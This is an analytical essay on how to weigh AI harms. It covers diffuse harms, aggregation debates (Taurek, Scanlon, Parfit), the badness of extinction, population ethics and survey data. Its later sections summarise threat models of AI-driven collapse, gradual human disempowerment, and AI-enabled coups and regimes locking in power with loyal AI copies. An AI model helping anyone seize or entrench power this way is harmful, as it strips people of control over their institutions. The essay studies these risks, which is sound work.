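Discrimination can also look more diffuse than it is. Suppose hiring software lowers a woman's chance of getting each job she applies for from 10% to 9.9%. No applicant could detect this, but over 10 million applications women would get 10,000 fewer jobs, and missing out on a job can be a serious harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. Those families bore all of a harm that was slight when averaged over the whole country.

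Small harms can also accumulate until a system fails. A hospital that lets AI schedule its staff may lose very little. But if hospitals, banks and power companies all came to depend on AI and nobody remembered how to work without it, a single fault could stop them all at once.

### Adding up losses and helping the worst off

Philosophers have mostly argued about losses that are small for each person. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, compares theories by asking whether a health service should ever prevent many cases of a lesser harm instead of saving one young adult's life, however many cases there are. The lesser harm is paraplegia in one choice and a mild headache lasting a day in the other.

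Utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, answer yes to both. So do prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are badly off, because the extra weight is finite and a large enough number can overcome it. People who follow the maximin principle, which always puts the worst-off person first, answer no to both.

Most people who answered an online survey agreed with none of these theories. Of 532 respondents, 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the life but no number of headaches could, 31% said that neither could, and 4% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve accepts that the sample doesn't represent the public. Still, if the public felt the same way, very few people would agree with simple addition.

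The case for adding harms across people is stronger than these numbers suggest. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, starts with one person who decides that fifty minor headaches would be worse than a single migraine. The decision makes sense because the fifty headaches would involve more suffering. If fifty different people each had one of the headaches, the total suffering would be about the same. Anyone who understands a sum of suffering within one life can therefore understand one across several lives.

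Parfit also suggests that people who refuse to add up headaches may really be concerned about the worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater loss, but whoever we don't help will end up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than the others. Anyone who would help the larger group does not believe that preventing a much greater loss always comes first.

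Maximin has its own problem, since it ranks preventing one death above preventing any number of cases of paraplegia. A funder who followed it would also have to ignore the Diffuse-harm scenario as long as anyone was in danger of something worse.

### Taurek's refusal to add

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up harms across people, even when the harms are equal. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek denies that we must save the five. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the others would lose more than he would. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

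He also argues that "suffering is not additive", because many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. Parfit replies that nobody thinks they do, only that the headaches could together be as bad as a migraine, which doesn't require anyone to feel them all. The writer C. S. Lewis had similarly argued that if two people in a room have toothache, nobody suffers twice the pain. Parfit answers that if only pain felt by one person counted, we might as well say that only pain felt at one moment counts, and then an hour of agony would be no worse than an instant of it.

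Taurek also argues that most people would let someone give the whole drug to a friend, David. If five deaths really were much worse than one, he thinks, a mere liking for David could not cancel the duty to prevent them. Parfit answers that people may give special weight to their own lives and the lives of those they love, but that a stranger with no such tie has no excuse for letting the five die.

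Taurek's view would make it very hard to set priorities among catastrophes. If the number of victims doesn't matter, the death of everyone alive is no worse than the death of one person, at least as far as the victims' own losses go. Most people who worry about extinction could not accept that, so they have to accept that some harms add up across people. They can still deny that trivial harms add up in the same way.

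### The transmitter room and limited aggregation

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example of such a denial is set in a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quoted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* and doubted that Scanlon's conclusion matched common moral convictions.

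Scanlon allows addition when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. This is limited aggregation, and Voorhoeve gives it a precise form:

1. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

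Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is relevant by imagining the person who has it choosing between their own interests and a stranger's. Someone about to become paraplegic is permitted to use their only medicine on themselves, even if it could save a stranger's life, so their claim is relevant to a death. Letting a stranger die to avoid a headache would be wrong, so no number of headaches can outweigh a life.

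Public reactions in Oregon give this view some support. In 1990, the public was outraged when officials ranking treatments for the state's Medicaid programme put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis because capping teeth was more cost-effective. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments without such protests. Voorhoeve answers that a few minor ailments turn into serious ones, and that people may pay more towards a system that covers their everyday complaints, in which case treating those complaints takes nothing away from dying patients.

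Limited aggregation gives strange results when there are more than two options. Suppose a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and the thousand cases outweigh one death. If we must choose between preventing the lost fingers and preventing the paraplegia, we should save the fingers. If saving a dying person is a third option, the fingers no longer count and we should prevent the paraplegia. The option of saving the dying person changes what we should do, even though we don't take it. Voorhoeve thinks this is reasonable, because saving fingers while someone dies would be disrespectful to that person, but preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia would not.

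Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, gives a harder case. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The 100 have the stronger total claim, so the crew heads towards them. Then it learns that someone in the larger group is dying. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest one present, the mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn back and save the smaller group because it learned that someone in the larger group was dying.

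The rule could instead compare each claim only with claims in the other group. But then one person's claim could count while the claim of another person facing the same impairment does not. Tomlin fears that every version of the rule has one fault or the other. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart argues that a related dilemma from Joe Horton does not defeat the view.

A real AI disaster would cause both grave and slight harms, so Tomlin's objection matters in practice. It would be absurd for a disaster to become a lower priority because it also killed someone.

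### From torture to headaches in small steps

Alastair Norcross, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have all discussed a different challenge to the idea that trivial harms can't outweigh grave ones. Versions of this "spectrum argument" differ in detail, but it can go like this:

1. One person suffers a year of torture.
2. It would be worse if 1,000 people each suffered a year of very slightly milder torture.
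3. It would be worse again if a million people each suffered something slightly milder than that.
4. After a finite number of such steps, an enormous number of people each have a mild headache.
5. If each outcome is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first. Enough headaches are therefore worse than a year of torture.

Norcross accepts the conclusion. He points out that people already trade lives for convenience. For example, lower speed limits would prevent some deaths, but most people don't think it is wrong to keep higher limits so that journeys are shorter for everyone.

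Temkin and Rachels question the last step, which assumes that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. Without transitivity, each outcome in the chain could be worse than the one before, and the torture could still be worse than the headaches. But the outcomes would then form a circle in which none is the worst, and a funder who always moved money to prevent something worse could keep moving it forever. Tomlin notes that this is less of a problem for Voorhoeve and Scanlon, whose principles are about whom to save. Whom we should save can reasonably depend on who else needs help, even if how bad an outcome is can't.

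Someone who believes in a lexical threshold rejects one of the earlier steps. They hold that at some point in the chain, the harm is so grave that no number of slightly milder harms could be worse, a relation Griffin called discontinuity. But harms just above and just below the threshold are almost the same. One person's pain just above it would matter more than a billion people's pain just below it, though hardly anyone could tell the two pains apart. There is still a jump if the threshold is called vague, though it is harder to say where it happens.

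A less drastic reply is that at some step the two outcomes are incommensurable, so the milder pain for many more people is not worse and the argument fails there. Parfit used this idea against a similar argument about populations, which moves in small steps from ten billion excellent lives to the conclusion that a vast number of lives barely worth living would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply works only if the two outcomes stay incommensurable however many people are added to the larger group. Chang, who defends parity, finds this implausible in general, since a big enough pay rise can always make one of two careers better, but she suggests that it may be true in a chain like this one.

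Of these replies, incommensurability seems the easiest to accept, because it doesn't require anyone to think that one person's pain is worse than almost the same pain for billions. In any case, the argument has limited bearing on AI. If the chain has 30 steps and the number of people grows a thousandfold at each, the headaches would need 10^90 sufferers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So even someone who accepts every step has no reason yet to think that 6 billion headaches are worse than a year of torture.

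### A million deaths or the Diffuse-harm scenario

Suppose a funder can prevent either the Diffuse-harm scenario or a disaster that kills a million people, each with 40 years left to live. The disaster would take away 40 million healthy years of life, and the Diffuse-harm scenario would take away 150 times as many.

| Position | Which to prevent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | The diffuse harm | Its total is 150 times as large |
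| Extra weight for the worst off | Depends on the weight | The deaths come first if a year lost to death counts more than 150 times as much |
| Maximin | The deaths | Those who die young are the worst off |
| Taurek's view | Either | Numbers don't count, and on Parfit's reading nobody has to prevent the greater harm |
| Limited aggregation | Depends on relevance | The diffuse harm counts only if each person's loss is relevant to a death |

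Limited aggregation could support either choice. Losing 2% of one's well-being resembles a faint headache at any moment, but for someone who lives through all 50 years it adds up to 50 × 0.02 = 1 year of full well-being. Under Voorhoeve's test, the choice depends on whether a person must accept that loss to save a stranger's life. If so, even one death outweighs the whole diffuse harm. If the person may refuse, the diffuse harm probably comes first by a wide margin. People will disagree about which choice is right because they disagree about how much morality requires them to sacrifice for strangers.

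The choice is clearer when considered as a risk to each person. If the disaster is equally likely to kill anyone, a million deaths among 8 billion people is a 1 in 8,000 risk for each person, which shortens the average person's life expectancy by less than two days. Almost anyone would accept that risk to avoid a harm equivalent to losing a year of life. This is a good reason to prevent the diffuse harm when nobody knows who would die, as is usually true of AI policy. It is a weaker reason when the victims are known in advance, for example because they all live in one city, since they would face certain death rather than a small risk.

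The result also depends heavily on the 2% figure. If each person lost only 0.01% of their well-being, the total would be 30 million healthy years, and the deaths would rank as worse even by simple addition. Nobody can measure such a small loss reliably, so anyone who says that a barely noticeable harm to billions is worse than a million deaths is relying on a guess.

### When small harms lead to collapse

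All these calculations assume that small harms stay small, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they may not. Most discussions of existential risk, including Toby Ord's, describe one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. The alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many less severe disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

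Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. By then, deepfakes and propaganda have destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't restore order because people no longer believe what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

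One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more closely connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That connectedness makes a global crisis more likely, but it doesn't show that the crisis would be permanent. The blackout in the scenario is also a huge disaster itself, so the scenario doesn't show that small harms would be enough on their own.

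Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it makes people look at how risks affect one another, and proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until someone runs them, there is little basis for estimating the probability of this kind of collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive kind.

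*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a less dramatic route to catastrophe. Companies and governments currently need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. If AI takes over these roles, those institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. People could eventually lose control of the economy, the state and their own culture, and be unable to get it back, even if each replacement looks sensible and no AI system rebels.

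One objection is that people with obedient AI systems could use them to notice the problem and protect their interests. But competition could make this difficult, because a company that keeps slower human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. This is plausible for companies, but it isn't inevitable, since governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies. It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be if people lost their influence but still lived well. As in the Oppression scenario, that depends on how much freedom and control matter apart from comfort.

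If small harms lead to extinction or permanent oppression, the size of each person's early loss is a poor measure of how bad they are. Suppose the Diffuse-harm scenario also raised the probability of the Extinction scenario by 2 percentage points. That would add an expected loss of 0.02 × 320 billion = 6.4 billion healthy years, more than the 6 billion from the diffuse harm itself. A funder should count this extra loss only once, under extinction. Anyone who wants to count a small harm as an existential risk has to explain how it would make a collapse more likely, and by roughly how much, because the mere possibility of collapse is not enough.

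### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

After the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction in May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They said that existing systems were already harming people, and that we could reduce those harms without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They also argued that people misusing AI would become dangerous long before a rogue system did, and that the regulations AI companies wanted would give those companies more power. A *Nature* editorial from the same period, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

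The argument from urgency has weakened since then. Lazar and colleagues believed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. By September 2026, Anthropic researchers such as Hubinger were warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The critics' worry about companies gaining power does not depend on how soon runaway AI arrives. Besides diffuse harms, they say that AI is already causing "much more concentrated harm", and some of the victims may have strong claims even under maximin.

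In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

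Reading about existential risks led people to rate AI as more capable of causing such catastrophes, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is some evidence of distraction. But this result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

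Everyday harms from AI may concern the public more than catastrophic ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings about existential risk have not produced lasting public action.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the Hoes and Gilardi study, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments only measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for new laws. To find out whether concern about extinction takes resources away from work on present harms, researchers would have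 to follow budgets, staff and legislation over several years.

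## How bad extinction is

The Extinction scenario's total of 320 billion years counts only people alive today, all of whom will eventually die anyway. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the risk of extinction affects people's patience, points out that humanity lasts because people die at different times, so each generation overlaps with the next. Extinction would leave no next generation, which many people think makes it worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

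The loss has three parts:

- the deaths of people now alive, with whatever pain and fear they involve
- the lives of future people who will never exist
- the end of what people share and hand down, such as science, art, languages and institutions

Two imaginary cases help separate the deaths extinction would cause from the loss of humanity's future. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Nobody dies early, but human history ends. The opposite case is a war that kills almost as many people as extinction would but leaves enough survivors to rebuild, so future people and much of human culture could still exist.

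### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

Parfit (1984) used such a war to ask which part of the loss matters most. He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone can agree that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace and that extinction is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. With 8 billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. Judging by deaths alone, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit thought most people would consider the first difference greater, but he believed the second was "very much" greater.

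His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If some people survive, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but would regret the lost progress in science, the arts and justice, since the greatest achievements probably lie in the future.

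The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If the 99% war left a few million people farming at subsistence level until they died out, it would destroy most of what Parfit valued, and killing the last 1% as well would add much less to the loss.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. On this view, it is a loss if a happy life never begins, even though the person who would have lived it never exists.

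This makes extinction enormously bad if the future would be good. If 8 billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, and each lived for 80 years, there would be 10^17 people in total. The deaths of everyone alive today would be less than a millionth of the total loss. Extinction would also be far worse than the Oppression scenario, since it would prevent more than three million times as many years of life as people would spend under the regime. But if the regime lasted as long as humanity did, it would affect all those future lives too, and the comparison would again depend on how bad life under it was.

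*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reaches even larger numbers by assuming that people settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each supported 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. Computers powered by a single star might instead run 10^25 simulated human minds, which would raise the loss to about 10^29 lives per second.

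Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would waste. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least that long. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but according to *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the term, writers now often use it for the loss from extinction.

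We can only guess how many people will live in the future, and other dangers could make that number much smaller. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century from other causes, it would survive for about 10,000 years on average, long enough for 10^12 people to live. That is far fewer than 10^17, but still more than a hundred times the number alive today.

The total view ranks populations by the sum of their members' well-being. It implies that a population of a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, is better than a population of 10 billion people with a well-being of 90 each, because the totals are 1,000 billion and 900 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers reject it.

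One way to avoid it is to limit how much value extra happy people can add in any one period. Extinction would still be very bad, because it would remove every later period. But Parfit thought it very implausible to limit the badness of suffering in the same way. If only the value of happiness is limited, a vast population where one person in ten billion has a miserable life would be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same lives were spread over many centuries. Parfit could not believe this either, and by 1984 he had found no theory that avoided all these problems.

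### Counting only people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views avoid the repugnant conclusion by denying that creating happy people makes the world better. The strictest versions hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so on this view extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who exist anyway. It would not be bad if it happened because everyone chose not to have children.

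Extinction is then about as bad as the simple total suggests. Bostrom, writing when there were six billion people, put the loss at 40 years for each of them and placed it in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On this view, psychological trauma and the suffering and death of existing people count against causing extinction, but the absence of future people and the loss of civilisation do not.

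The main difficulty for these views is the non-identity problem. Parfit imagines a woman called Clare, who knows that any child she conceives now will have a disease and die of it at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the child who lives to forty has no complaint, since that child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. The strict person-affecting view therefore implies that Clare does nothing wrong by conceiving now.

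The same problem arises for whole societies. A cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods centuries later also changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people who die in those floods would not have existed under a cleaner policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the cheap policy is not worse for any of them, and on a strict person-affecting view we have no reason to reject it. Some philosophers say we do have a reason to avoid such policies, but a weaker one than we would have if the policies made particular people worse off.

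The problem also affects the Oppression scenario. A worldwide regime would change who was born, so after a few generations almost none of its subjects would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, then under the strict view only the harm to people alive when the regime began would count.

However, this doesn't prove the total view. Someone could hold that if a given number of people will exist, it is better for them to be people with better lives, but that it is not better for more people to exist. Parfit thought most people would accept the first claim and many would doubt the second. This position gives a reason to count the regime's future victims but not the people whom extinction would prevent from existing, so it offers some support for the uneven count in which oppression can be worse than extinction.

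Person-affecting views can also favour taking huge risks with AI. Everyone alive today will die of old age unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 2,000. Even if there were a 90% chance that it killed everyone at once, building it would give them 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 years on average. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only existing people count. He says in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance. Most people would probably refuse such a gamble, which suggests that they care about something besides the life expectancy of people now alive.

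### Valuing humanity for its own sake

People may care about humanity itself. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen distinguishes philosophers who want more happy lives from those, such as G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who think it is important to conserve valuable things that already exist. Someone can want a language or a species to survive without wanting as many speakers or animals as possible. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its purpose if they knew that nobody would live after them.

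Views of this kind explain why extinction could be much worse than the 99% war without relying on trillions of possible people. But it is hard to derive an exchange rate from them. A funder could agree that humanity is irreplaceable in the way a great painting is and still not know how many deaths extinction is equal to.

*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo) argues against giving humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of the people in it. One problem is that this value could conflict with what people want. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova 2026) describes the last few people agreeing to be sterilised because they see no point in continuing. Stopping them would be paternalistic. If the value of humanity's existence justified stopping them anyway, it would seem to matter more than the people themselves. But if it could never justify overriding people's wishes, it may add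 little to the case against extinction.

It is also unclear what has to survive. As *'Humanity'* argues, whether and how to prevent extinction often depends on what people take humanity to mean, which depends on what they value about humans. Someone who values knowledge might not mind if intelligent machines replaced us and continued our science, while someone who values human families and traditions would consider that a total loss.

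### If the future could be worse than nothing

The total view makes extinction terrible only if the future is good on balance. Its badness is:

badness of extinction = loss to people now alive + expected value of the future after them

Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1 unit to people now alive. If humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a bad one worth −100. The expected value of the future is then 90 − 10 = 80, and the badness of extinction is 80 + 1 = 81. But if the bad future is worth −1,000, the expected value is 90 − 100 = −10 and the badness of extinction is −10 + 1 = −9, so on these assumptions preventing extinction would do more harm than good.

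There are serious reasons to consider whether human extinction would be bad overall. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some people give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and that others think humans do so much harm to animals that our early extinction would be an improvement. Parfit, however, argued that pessimism was fairly plausible in earlier centuries but that our successors could prevent most human suffering. His argument shows that a good future is possible, but people who can prevent suffering may choose not to, so it doesn't show how likely that future is.

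None of this would justify killing anyone. Akova separates the value of extinction from the value of the process that leads to it, including how much people suffer and whether they consent. An AI system that killed billions of people in agony, without their consent, would commit an atrocity even if the future would have been bad. The calculation matters more to a funder deciding how much weight to give future generations. In the example, changing one guess turned 80 units of future value into −10, so an estimate that preventing extinction has a very large expected benefit is only as reliable as the forecast it uses.

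### What counts as an existential catastrophe

People who study these risks often group extinction with other disasters as existential catastrophes, which avoids comparing them. Greaves examines what the term should mean. The simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, is too broad, because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, and it would not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into another species and lived well. "Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" solves both problems but leaves out a permanent dictatorship in which most people live badly.

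The most common definitions, from Bostrom and Toby Ord, refer instead to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, these definitions also leave out too much. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense, but the dictatorship is clearly a catastrophe.

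Greaves therefore prefers a definition in terms of expected value: an existential catastrophe permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. To find the fraction, compare the loss with what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly:

fraction lost = expected value lost because of the event ÷ expected value lost through immediate, painless extinction

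Expected value depends on the available evidence, but an event can be a catastrophe without anyone knowing it. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship secretly uses AI to make itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. The catastrophe happens when the dictatorship becomes permanent, rather than when its subjects later find out.

Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%. By the 50% threshold, a dictatorship that destroyed 60% of the future's value would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. So would a future full of suffering that was three times as bad as extinction, and so five times as bad as the dictatorship. A funder who wants to reduce "existential risk" still has to decide how to divide the money between these two risks.

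The definition also assumes part of the answer by using extinction as the benchmark. Greaves acknowledges that this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who disagree would need a different benchmark. Under this definition, the Oppression and Suffering scenarios might not count, because they last 300 years. If humanity recovered and flourished for a billion years afterwards, it would have lost only a tiny fraction of its future.

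### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. In the British control group, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked participants who gave this ranking whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

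The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One was about zebras, and another about a catastrophe that sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and go on to a long future. In the utopian version, survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

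| Group | Basic question | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of long-term effects | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People whose main cause is existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the victims and neglect the long-term effects, because more of them found extinction uniquely bad when it resulted from sterility, which killed nobody, or when they read about the future. The increase for sterility was not statistically significant among Americans. This explanation is plausible, but some participants may have held a person-affecting view. Half of the British group still did not find extinction uniquely bad after reading about the future,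 and in a separate American survey, people were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

The results for the utopian future are harder to interpret because that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the simple reminder did not mention. Some participants may have been reacting to the loss of culture rather than the loss of happy lives.

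Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad if it happened within about a century, compared with 78% of Americans in 2019. Between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The Americans' main reasons for thinking it bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died, so people seem to care about more than the number of deaths. But Coleman and colleagues did not ask participants to compare extinction with a smaller catastrophe, so they did not retest the main 2019 result.

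Research has found that thinking extinction is bad doesn't necessarily lead people to make preventing it their top priority. Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social goals, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction within a hundred years, but thought the chance would have to be 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. A short course in expected value did not change how people prioritised extinction prevention.

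### Eight million expected lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a simple argument for working on AI safety that doesn't depend on any view about future generations. He had agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on the problem. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if they could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

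If mathematicians cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%, they would save about 8 million lives on average (0.001 × just over 8 billion people). If they instead removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, the risk would fall only to 9.99%, and they would save about 800,000 lives on average.

Gowers counts everyone alive today equally, whether they have one year left or eighty. At an average of 40 years each, eight million lives come to 320 million years of life. Like the cost-benefit studies by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, the calculation leaves out future people and the end of human culture. Cutting the risk of Parfit's 99% war by the same amount would save 7.92 million lives, so by this count extinction is barely worse than the war.

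Counting future people makes the result far larger. The same cut in risk would add a billion lives on average if 10^12 people would live after us barring extinction, and 100 trillion if 10^17 would. Someone who expects those lives to be good can treat eight million as a minimum. That minimum may justify funding the institute, whatever the right theory of population ethics is. It is much less useful for choosing between preventing extinction and preventing a permanent dictatorship, because a regime that killed nobody would score zero in a count of deaths.

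## How bad permanent oppression is

A regime that kills nobody could still do great harm if people could never get rid of it. Judging how much harm requires a view on how long the regime would last and what is bad about living under it.

Oppression is entrenched when the people living under a regime have no realistic way to end it. Writers on AI treat this as one kind of lock-in. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, uses that term for any feature of the world, typically a bad one, that becomes stable for centuries or longer, so the 300-year Oppression scenario would qualify. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain than before. Under this definition, a dictator who could give up power at any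 time, but almost certainly never will, has still locked in a dictatorship.

### Why past dictatorships ended

Totalitarian regimes, which demand complete obedience to the state, have not lasted long so far. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, and the Soviets ruled Russia for 74. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the collapse of such regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the difficulty of finding successors who will keep the system going.

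In extracts from a book chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes fell early by accident or because such regimes can't last. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. A regime outlives its leader only if the next leaders still believe in it. But while free countries exist, it has to either expose those future leaders to foreign influences or fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

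AI could help a regime with all of these problems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize power once loyal AI systems can replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse its orders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI also greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a regime could handle succession by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

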